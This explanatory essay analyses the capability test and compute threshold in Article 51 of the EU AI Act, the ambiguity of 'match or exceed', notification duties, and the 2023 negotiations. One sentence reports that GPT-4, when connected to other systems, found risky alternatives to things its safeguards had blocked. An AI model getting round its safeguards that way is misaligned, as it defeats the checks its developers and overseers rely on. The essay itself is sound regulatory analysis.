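# High-impact capabilities assessed by evaluation: the capability test in Article 51 of the EU AI Act

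## What does the AI Act classify, and by which routes?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. How the law treats a system depends largely on what people use it for. Chapter V separately covers the models inside these products. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes a system once a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on a language model.

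Classifying models by use works badly because a developer cannot list all of a model's uses in advance. One language model can tutor a child, debug a bank's software and help a stranger write malware. Chapter V classifies models by how general they are and then, for the heavier duties, mainly by how capable they are.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), a general-purpose AI model is one that performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and that developers can build into many downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. It contains no number, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give a rough criterion: more than 10^23 arithmetic operations used in training, together with an ability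 to generate text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that is about the amount of computation typically used to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large dataset. The figure is only indicative, so a model above it may be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough.

The Act places fairly light duties on most general-purpose models and heavier ones on models "with systemic risk". Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value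 chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The European Commission's published Q&A gives as examples lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

Classification therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "high-impact capabilities", which point 64 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The terms of this comparison are not entirely clear, and the standard moves whenever the best models improve. Read strictly, points 64 and 65 together also exclude any harm that a mediocre model could cause just as well, however grave. The Commission reads them a little less strictly, accepting in its Q&A that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding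 (the software and tools that developers build around a model).

### What classification adds

The Act places its duties on the provider, the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

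Article 55 adds four duties once a model counts as one with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the authorities without undue delay;
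- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

Classification also removes the open-source exemption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the compute threshold described below, or after it becomes known that the model will cross it.

The Act uses evaluation for two purposes. Under Article 51, an evaluation determines whether a model belongs in the class, so it has to establish where the model stands relative to the frontier. Under Article 55, a provider evaluates a model that has already been classified, to find and reduce its risks. This second kind of evaluation can succeed without comparing models, because it may be enough to learn that the model gives dangerous help with a pathogen.

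### The structure of Article 51

The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the consolidated text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 contains two conditions, and meeting either one is enough for classification.

Point (a) is the capability test. A model falls into the class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the evaluation of those capabilities must use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks and indicators. The wording does not require an authority to decide that the model meets this condition.

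Under point (b), the Commission designates a model by decision, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a), taking into account criteria in an annex. Those criteria cover much more than test scores. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the legislators' explanation of the scheme, mentions the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

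Paragraph 2 contains the compute presumption. If the computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities "pursuant to paragraph 1, point (a)". Those last words settle how the parts fit together. Compute is not a third condition beside capability and designation. It is a way of meeting the capability test without running an evaluation:

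- more than 10^25 operations → presumed high-impact capabilities → point (a) met → model with systemic risk.

The recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can use the procedure in Article 52 to argue that the model lacks the capabilities the law presumes. Article 51 does not presume that a model below the threshold lacks those capabilities, so a model trained with only 9 × 10^24 operations still satisfies point (a) as written if it matches the most advanced models.

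The Commission's own explanations blur this a little. Its general FAQ names the first route after the proxy, calling it the "compute threshold condition", but describes it in terms of the capability test, as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The FAQ also presents designation as the provision that accounts for risky models below the threshold, without mentioning that such a model might meet the capability test directly. This is a fair enough description of what happens in practice, but an incomplete reading of Article 51.

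Under paragraph 3, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts, when necessary, to change the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, so that the thresholds reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law without a full new legislative procedure. The drafting is slightly odd because paragraph 1 contains no numerical threshold. The closest thing to one is the level of the most advanced models. In the consolidated text of July 2026, the compute figure was still 10^25, and the article named no benchmark, score or test procedure.

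### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: roughly, one addition or multiplication on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. For the language models now in use, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

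A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from what the computer does with each one. To make a prediction it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. To work out how each parameter should change in the light of the error, it needs about twice as many again, which makes four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any given token. For those, only the active parameters count.)

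The Commission's guidelines include a worked case, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports: a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP,

the same figure as in the guidelines. This model falls a little short of the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models. It would need about 130 times as much compute to reach 10^25. A model with 100 billion parameters would get there after about 17 trillion tokens.

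One can also count operations by multiplying the time the chips ran by their speed. Another example in the guidelines has 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies about 4.9 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, roughly half the chip's rated peak for the number format common in training.

Under Recital 111, the legal total includes all computation meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The 6 × parameters × tokens figure for the main training run therefore underestimates the legal total for a model whose developer did a lot of this additional work.

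### Benchmarks, evaluations and elicitation

Compute measures what went into a model. The capability test concerns what the model can do, and finding that out takes different instruments.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems with automatic checks for whether each solution works. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, people can compare the scores of different models. Evaluation is a broader term for any organised attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do. It may involve running a benchmark, having specialists probe the model for weeks, or comparing how well people carry out a task with and without the model's help.

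Elicitation means the arrangements testers use to draw out a model's abilities: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, and the number of tokens the model may use to work through a problem. Suppose two teams give the same model the same programming problems. One team allows a single, immediate answer, while the other lets the model run its code, read the error messages and try again for an hour. The second score may well be much higher, so a score describes a model only under the arrangements used. Article 51(1)(a) requires the tools and methodologies to be "appropriate" but does not specify these arrangements.

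### Institutions, dates and the 2026 amendments

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's in-house science service, and the Commission drew on the JRC's pool of experts for the 2025 guidelines. The scientific panel is a group of experts that can send the alerts leading to designation. Article 51 took shape in 2023 in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission agree on the final text of a law.

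The duties in Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers did not, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The Commission could not formally enforce the duties until its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, obtaining access to models for evaluation, requiring measures to reduce risk, and asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

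The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers did. They responded to complaints that the Act's technical standards were late and, as Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) notes, to considerable geopolitical pressure to ease the burden on technology companies. Their main effect was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They did not change the rules for classifying models. The list of changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes from Article 50 straight to Article 56, and the line in Article 113 that set the date for Chapter V is unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* likewise finds no suspension or deferral of the duties for general-purpose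 models.

The Omnibus reprinted the article that governs delegated acts, including those under Article 51(3), but left the terms for these unchanged. The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the period renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke the power at any time or block an individual act within three months, which they can extend by another three. So the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks without new legislation, but either the Parliament or the Council can stop it.

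The amendments matter more for the AI Office's capacity, which is a practical constraint on any test that requires someone to examine models. They made the Office responsible for more AI systems, including those built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and they entitle it to "adequate resources" without naming a sum. A few days before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

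The European Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The mildest of these powers is the request for information. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

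## What does it take to "match or exceed" the most advanced models?

Mätzler reports that when the AI Office sent its first requests for information, it expected providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. A provider can check the compute presumption by multiplication. For the capability test, however, it has to work out what Article 3(64) means by capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded" in the most advanced models, and neither the rest of the Act nor the Commission's guidance settles this.

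### What the words leave open

The plural "models" suggests a comparison with a group of leading models, but the definition doesn't specify how large the group is or whether a new model has to match its strongest member or only its weakest. If matching the weakest is enough and "match" allows any margin, the bar can keep falling, because a model slightly behind the weakest member joins the group, becomes its weakest member, and lowers the bar for the next one.

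The Commission reads "the most advanced models" as referring to a group. In its July 2025 guidelines, it treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst" the most advanced models. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an older set of questions and answers, likewise describes a model in the class as "one of the most advanced models at that point in time" and adds that only a handful of companies develop such models. Neither document gives a number of models or a margin.

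The definition also doesn't specify which capabilities count, because it refers to "capabilities" without "all", "any" or "overall". Reading it as "any" makes sense if the concern is danger, since a model that matches the leading models in biology could help someone build a weapon even if it is poor at other tasks. But then a model that ties for first place at translating Portuguese would also qualify, which is very unlikely to be what the legislators wanted. Reading it as "all" might exclude even the leading models, because the best model at programming may not be the best at biology.

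Comparing models on their overall capabilities fits Recital 111 best. According to the European Commission's page for that recital, the tools and benchmarks for the test should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". Someone would still have to choose which skills to compare and how much weight to give each, and a measure that predicts generality well may predict systemic risk poorly.

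The word "recorded" is also unclear, because the Act creates no register of what models can do. A provider might look at the leading companies' release announcements, public leaderboards, or unpublished results held by the AI Office. Results for the same model can differ a lot between these sources, depending on how its capabilities were elicited.

The word "recorded" also applies only to the most advanced models, so the test compares their recorded capabilities with all the capabilities the candidate has. A candidate could therefore meet the test through an ability nobody has discovered, even though undiscovered abilities in the leading models do not raise the bar. This is a realistic worry, since Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

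An unreleased model that is stronger than any on the market presumably does not count among the "most advanced models", because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research prototypes.

Much of the record comes from the companies that the law regulates. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria and internal know-how. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and Lena points out that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Under the capability test, a leading company that tests its model lightly and publishes a low score lowers the bar for the class and may bring its rivals' models into it.

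The definition also sets no date for the comparison. Under the guidelines, when a provider disputes the presumption, the Commission will consider whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Notification may come months before training ends, so the Commission may have to compare a forecast for one model with results that other models have already achieved. A model that would have been at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission may be well behind it by release.

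The word "evaluated" in Article 51(1)(a) is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model meets the condition only after someone has evaluated it, or it could simply describe how to find out whether the model meets it. The first reading would have the perverse result that a provider could keep a model out of the class by never testing it. The Commission's guidelines point to the second reading, because they give the condition as having high-impact capabilities and cover tools and benchmarks in a separate paragraph on how to judge whether a model has them.

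### Four models and two skills

A small invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose that only four models exist and only two skills matter, programming and biology. Suppose also that everyone accepts the scores, which run from 0 to 100. Here are three readings of "match or exceed":

- **Any skill:** the model equals the best recorded score in at least one skill.
- **Best overall:** the model equals the best recorded average.
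- **Leading group:** the model's average is within five points of the best.

| Model | Programming | Biology | Average | Any skill | Best overall | Leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 95 | 50 | 72.5 | in | out | out |
| Birch | 80 | 80 | 80 | out | in | in |
| Cedar | 58 | 90 | 74 | in | out | out |
| Dogwood | 78 | 76 | 77 | out | out | in |

The first reading puts Ash and Cedar in the class, the second puts only Birch there, and the third adds Dogwood. Every model is in the class under at least one reading, but none is under all three. If a model had to match the best score in both skills, the class would be empty.

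The weights matter too. If biology counts double because it seems more dangerous, Cedar's average rises to about 79 while Birch's stays at 80. Cedar then joins the leading group without being retrained or retested. The five-point margin is also arbitrary. With a two-point margin, Dogwood would drop out of the original comparison.

Real cases are harder than this example because they involve dozens of possible skills and disputed scores. But even with perfect measurement, the test in the example has several possible answers. Better benchmarks alone would therefore not settle what Article 3(64) means, and someone with authority has to choose an interpretation.

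### A standard that rises with the frontier

Suppose a fifth model, Elm, scores 97 in programming and 92 in biology. Elm beats both records, and its average of 94.5 is more than fourteen points above Birch's. Under all three readings, Elm is now the only model in the class. The other four have dropped out even though their scores haven't changed. If Cedar's score of 90 in biology meant it could help someone culture a pathogen before Elm arrived, Cedar can still do so now.

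In its guidelines, the European Commission does not consider the standard to refer to "a fixed level of capabilities", and it expects the relevant level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. It offered some justification in its older questions and answers, where it said that the most advanced models may bring new risks because they push the state of the art, and that society may adapt to models that were once advanced.

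This argument is reasonable for some dangers. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders can use it, or a better one, to find and fix the same flaws. The argument is weaker where defences improve slowly, as they may against a new pathogen. The definition treats both cases alike because it includes no measure of harm or of how well society has adapted.

There was also early evidence against tying risk so closely to the newest models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary on the political agreement of December 2023, examined the risks OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, and found that most had already appeared in smaller predecessors. The one risk it identified as newly observed arose from connecting the model to other systems, which let it find risky alternatives to things its safeguards had blocked. The commentary questioned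 why the law should be limited to new risks when a known one could become systemic later. One model from 2023 cannot show how later models behave, but the objection does not depend on GPT-4, because a risk can grow as more people use a model, even if that model is no longer among the most advanced.

The relative standard can also err by covering harmless models. If every model on the market were harmless, the best of them would still match the most advanced models under an overall comparison. Its provider could then argue under Article 52(2) that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, a procedure discussed later with the disputes over compute and capability.

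Older models may not leave the class as easily as Elm's rivals did. The compute threshold does not rise automatically, so a model that crossed 10^25 operations in 2023 is still above it. The Act also provides no clear way to remove a model from the class once newer ones have overtaken it. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, allows a provider to present arguments against classification "with its notification". A provider whose model the Commission designated under the annex criteria can request a reassessment after six months, but there is no similar request for a model that entered through point (a).

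A model can enter the class on capability alone, without crossing the compute threshold. No official decision puts such a model in the class, so perhaps none is needed to remove it. Its provider would then have to track the most advanced models and judge when its own duties had ended, and the Commission might disagree.

Two early commentaries found the Act's definitions circular. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, calls the definition of systemic risk "somewhat tautological" and sees the same fault in "high-impact capabilities". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the definitions as "tautologically structured" and predicts that inconsistent interpretation will lead more providers to contest their classification. The charge is a little too strong, because a ranking of all models by an agreed measure would identify the leaders without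 anyone first having to know which models have high-impact capabilities. But the Act provides no such ranking, and the guidelines worsen the problem by treating "high-impact capabilities" and "amongst the most advanced models" as equivalent without defining either independently.

Genna compares this with the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which sets stricter rules for the largest ones. Legislators knew the platform market well enough to set parameters such as user numbers. They tried to draw a similar line for AI models when even the main companies in that market, and their effects, were still fairly new.

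### The duty to notify, and who must evaluate

Under Article 52(1), the provider of a model that meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The notification must include enough information to demonstrate that the condition is met.

A provider plans a large training run and reserves the chips in advance, so it can estimate the total compute before the run begins. Under the guidelines, if that estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures (e.g. 2.3 × 10^25) and explain the method and any approximations.

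The early deadline applies during the development phase, although the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In its older questions and answers, the Commission defends this deadline by arguing that providers can know in advance whether they will cross the compute threshold.

The same deadline is much harder to apply to capability. A developer can forecast benchmark scores but cannot fix them in advance. It may discover an ability in its final tests, or a customer may discover one months after release by giving the model better tools. The provider also needs to know its rivals' results. Suppose a company forecasts in March that by June its model will equal the best score at the time of the forecast. If another company releases a better model in May, the forecast may be correct, but the model still won't match the best models in June. Whether it had "become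 known" in March that the model would meet the condition depends on whether it must match the best models of March or those of June.

The Act does not specify who must carry out the evaluation. Since the provider must notify the Commission, the provider presumably makes the first assessment. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's account of the guidelines, describes classification as the provider's "initial self-assessment". In that account, though, the provider's job at this stage is to calculate training compute, and nobody has to run a benchmark.

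Article 55 requires providers to evaluate a model with state-of-the-art tools, but only once the model is in the class. A provider that is unsure whether its model belongs there has no separate duty to test it to that standard. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the documentation every provider must keep includes details of testing and evaluation results, so the Commission still has some evidence to examine. The AI Office can also use its enforcement powers to check a provider's judgement, but those powers do not oblige it to test every model that might be near the frontier.

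The guidelines leave further specification of the tools to delegated acts. The Act names no benchmark, so a provider that wanted to apply the test today would have to choose its own.

The Commission has nevertheless given some indication of what it would consider. Its fullest account of the test concerns providers who are above the compute threshold and argue that their models lack high-impact capabilities. The European Commission tells them to include the benchmark results they have or expect, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. It strongly advises them to add anything else that bears on capability, such as:

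- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the amount of training data and how the developer selected and processed it;
- the training techniques;
- the kinds of input and output, the expected use of tools, and how much text the model can take in at once.

The Commission will then weigh this evidence together with the model's training compute, including how far the total exceeds 10^25, even when the provider is arguing that compute misrepresents the model's capabilities. This is defensible, because a model far above the threshold is less likely to be an exception than one just over it. But it means the assessment is not independent of compute, and the guidelines do not explain what benchmark results would outweigh the compute figure.

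The European Commission's earlier *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published that April, shows why the Commission was reluctant to rely on benchmarks. The AI Office judged them "still too immature" to provide reliable criteria for classification. It preferred training compute, which it called an imperfect proxy but "currently the best metric for legal certainty".

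That judgement concerned the lower boundary, where a model first counts as general-purpose. The Office wanted a check that many small developers could make easily, but this reason does not apply near the frontier, where the companies are few and well funded. The concern about reliability still applies. If benchmarks could not reliably identify a general-purpose model, they seem unlikely to be ready for determining which models match the best.

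Even then, the Office used benchmarks in one of its examples, a model trained only on speech, which the draft presumption for text and image models did not cover. Benchmarks showed that the model could do a similar range of tasks about as well as text models, and the Office concluded that it should count as general-purpose. A footnote in the final guidelines leaves open using benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose. For deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes a proposal for combining several benchmarks into one capability measure.

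### Does the test bind a provider below the compute threshold?

A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations that equals the best on the market by any sensible measure would meet point (a) as written. The test also seems to bind its provider, because Article 52(1) requires notification when that condition is met and doesn't mention compute. In a non-binding summary of Article 52 in the Act's official explorer, the Commission also describes the duty as arising when a model "meets the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities".

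The European Commission's guidelines take a narrower view, tying notification to "a requirement leading to the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities". Two footnotes list the only requirements that count until a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks, and both depend on compute. The first is the compute threshold. The second applies to a company that modifies someone else's model, if the original already has high-impact capabilities and the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

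So on the Commission's reading, the provider of the 6 × 10^24 model does not have to notify the Commission. Yet under the same guidelines, a model enters the class as soon as it meets either condition in Article 51(1), and its provider must comply with the relevant obligations from that moment. Taken literally, this means the provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

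The tension matters in practice if the Commission later designates the model, because the guidelines give two different start dates for the heavier duties. If the Commission designates a model under the annex criteria, the duties begin when it informs the provider. If the provider broke its duty to notify, they begin earlier, when the model met point (a), and the Commission may fine the provider. Only the first case fits the footnotes for the 6 × 10^24 model, because under them its provider had no duty to notify.

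Recital 111 gives the narrower view some support. It presumes systemic risk directly from crossing the compute threshold, whereas Article 51(2) presumes only high-impact capabilities. The recital also allows designation of models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold". This suggests that the legislators may have seen the threshold as the working boundary of the class and designation as a way to handle exceptions. But recitals help to interpret an EU law and cannot override its articles, and Article 51 keeps point (a) separate from the compute threshold.

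The Act is therefore better read as applying the capability test to models below 10^25 as well, though their providers currently have little reason to fear a fine for failing to notify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has committed to basing enforcement on the guidelines, so it would be awkward for it to fine a provider that had followed their footnotes.

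Later official texts have not resolved the matter. The Commission's general FAQ on the guidelines tells providers to notify it of models with systemic risk, but mentions the two-week deadline only for models that meet the compute threshold. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes another AI Office FAQ, on how the classification relates to compute thresholds, and mentions no new capability measure. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, still summarises the law as regulating these models "according to their capabilities". That is how the Act is designed, but under the guidelines a provider's duty to notify the Commission depends on a compute calculation.

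Legal commentators differ on how much force the capability test has without the compute threshold. Bird & Bird gives it little, since on its account the provider calculates compute first and raises capability only to contest the result. Genna gives it more, calling the threshold a simple presumption that the Commission can overcome "both positively and negatively", so it could classify a model below the threshold as systemic or exempt one above it. He worries about how much power this gives the Commission, which he thinks could conduct a real industrial policy by choosing which models count as systemic. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also expected capability to matter in its own right. Smaller models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones, so it predicted that any compute threshold would become less useful over time and that the Commission might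 turn to other criteria.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, describes the breadth as deliberate because the standard is expected to evolve. It also gives a practical reason to doubt that compute can stand in for capability. The firm has seen institutions fine-tune openly available models and quickly change what those models could do, using modest datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. Such a modification could bring a model level with the most advanced ones without meeting either trigger in the guidelines.

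The Commission could still designate such a model if it found capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those in point (a). It would be applying the same undefined standard, but it would have to commit to an answer. In its decision, it would fix the date and identify the evidence. A provider could then challenge the decision in court, which might produce a binding interpretation of "match or exceed".

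## How did evaluated capability enter the 2023 negotiations?

No EU institution entered the negotiations proposing to sort models by capability. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts that the Commission's 2021 proposal required little more of model developers than cooperation with the firms that built on their work. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, and limited its rules to high-risk uses. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on every "foundation model", then the usual term for what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model.

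The Parliament's text mentioned both benchmarks and compute, according to Bas's research note from that autumn, *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*. Providers would have had to describe their models' benchmark performance, and the planned AI Office would have issued guidelines on which training runs counted as large. But neither the scores nor the size of the training run would have changed a provider's duties.

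### A capability tier without a way to measure capability

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) includes a capability tier. Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states, sent this note of 17 October to their ambassadors to prepare for a trilogue a week later. For foundation models, it offered "landing zones", meaning possible compromises, rather than draft articles. One would put extra duties on "very capable foundation models", including testing by outside experts and checks by independent auditors.

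The presidency defined these models as having capabilities that went beyond "the current state-of-the-art" and that people might not yet fully understand. As written, this is stricter than the Act's present standard, because a model that only equalled the best existing ones would not qualify.

The presidency could not apply this definition directly, because there were "not yet tools and methodologies to predict and measure" such capabilities. It therefore turned to training compute, a proxy that researchers had identified. It gave no number for the threshold, which would correspond to what people expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that the law would capture the most advanced models when it entered into force. The presidency acknowledged that the proxy came from very recent research on large language models alone, and it mentioned the amount of training data and the number of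 high-risk applications built on a model as further measures.

A provider whose model reached the threshold would have to notify the AI Office, and could use the notification to show that the model did not qualify as very capable. In exceptional cases, the Office could also treat a model below the threshold as very capable, notably if scientists had raised concerns and the Office had investigated. These rules already contained most of the mechanisms in Articles 51 and 52.

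But the October plan also linked compute to measured capability in a way that the Act does not. The presidency thought it "essential" that the Commission could later lay down concrete tools for predicting and measuring capability, and the compute threshold would then move "on the basis of these tools". If tests had shown that models trained with 5 × 10^24 operations had caught up with the frontier, that would have been a reason to lower the threshold. Article 51(3) has only a looser version of this, in which the thresholds should reflect the state of the art.

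The October note used benchmarks for a different purpose. Every provider of a foundation model, very capable or not, would evaluate it with standardised tools, "i.e. benchmarks", and document the results. So the presidency was willing to use benchmarks to describe a model but not to classify it. The distinction is defensible because a rough score can help a firm choose between models, but a score that decides a company's legal duties has to hold up when that company disputes it.

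The Parliament's negotiators had no ready answer either. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led its work on the Act, told Euronews (2023) that any definition would include models such as ChatGPT because it was "at the top of the food chain" in power. He added that negotiators were still "hard at work" on technical criteria for identifying which models should be in scope.

### Openness, crash tests or compute

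The European AI Forum, an association of European AI companies, rejected the compute threshold on 24 October, the day of the trilogue. Its joint statement with the firms Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), asserted that there was "no correlation" between a certain number of FLOP and a model's capabilities, beyond the fact that the model might be large.

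They gave no data for this, and their account of the unit was confused. They described FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, not the total computation used in training, and linked it to ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips developers use to train large models. Their warning that a fixed metric would need constant updating and would be easy to circumvent was more convincing.

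The European AI Forum proposed sorting models by openness rather than by measured capability. A provider that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties, while one that kept its model closed would face outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. A very capable open model would therefore have had the same light duties as a weak one.

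Google also objected to using compute as the criterion, but it argued for testing performance. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), written that October to influence the negotiations, Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable. It argued that this held only while the architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same, and that in practice all of these kept changing. Small models such as LLaMA and Mistral 7B had already performed surprisingly well. If the law had to include an extra tier, Google wanted entry to depend on benchmarks and evaluations of a model's outputs. It compared these to crash tests, which don't depend on how the car was built.

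The crash-test comparison shows that Google had a different test in mind from the one in Article 51. A crash test measures a car with its seat belts and airbags in place, and Google wanted benchmarks to take account of a model's safety features, so a powerful model with good safeguards could do well. The test in Article 51(1)(a) depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models. Google wrote that capability is different from risk, and that a less capable model might be more dangerous in some settings.

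Google also conceded that the field was "very nascent" and that the benchmarks it was recommending were not yet commonly established. It wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, partly because any indicators already fixed in law would be out of date by then. This worry was reasonable, but relying on codes meant that the tier would have no working trigger until companies, experts and regulators agreed on one. Google's first preference was to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, so a long delay might have suited it, though that does not weaken its argument about compute.

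Guillem Bas drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same immaturity. He worked at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that studies catastrophic risks, and had already recommended a compute threshold of 10^24 operations in Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, where he wrote that regulators should complement it with other benchmarks. His later research note took up the October category of very capable models and examined what those benchmarks might be. He considered two kinds of evidence:

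- scores on broad test collections such as MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM;
- the number of tasks a model can perform from an existing list, such as the O*NET database of occupations.

Bas thought these tests arguably gave the most accurate picture of what a model could do, but advised against adopting them for the time being. Results were hard to compare in a standard way, and the best models soon reached the top of the scale. Developers could also train a model to do badly on a particular test. This last objection is specific to regulation, because a company normally wants a high score but may prefer a low one when it is near a legal threshold. Tests of how well a model generalises to new kinds of task might avoid the problem, but they needed more work.

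He advised starting with compute, whose practical advantages he set out at length, and letting the regulator use benchmarks at its discretion. He also wanted to keep numbers out of the law. His proposed definition of a very capable model required "a wide range of high capabilities resulting from a resource-intensive training process" and left the Commission to set the benchmarks and thresholds. A highly capable model would therefore have been outside the class if its training had not been resource-intensive, whereas under Article 51 capability alone is enough.

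The final Act is closer to Bas's advice than to Google's or the European AI Forum's, since it starts from compute and lets the Commission add benchmarks. But the presidency's October note already contained similar ideas, so the resemblance doesn't show that Bas influenced the drafting.

### November: new criteria and a political dispute

According to press reports, the presidency circulated a first draft of duties for foundation models in early November that labelled the most powerful ones "high-impact". On 8 November the offices of Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, sent other members of the Parliament a reaction suggesting four criteria for identifying such models. One was performance benchmarks, which still had to be developed. In the October note, benchmarks had only been a way to document models.

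Two days later the talks broke down over a different question. According to Bareis (2023), Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the three governments objected to binding rules for foundation models in the Act itself. In both accounts, the dispute was about whether to have strict rules at all, not whether compute or test scores should trigger them.

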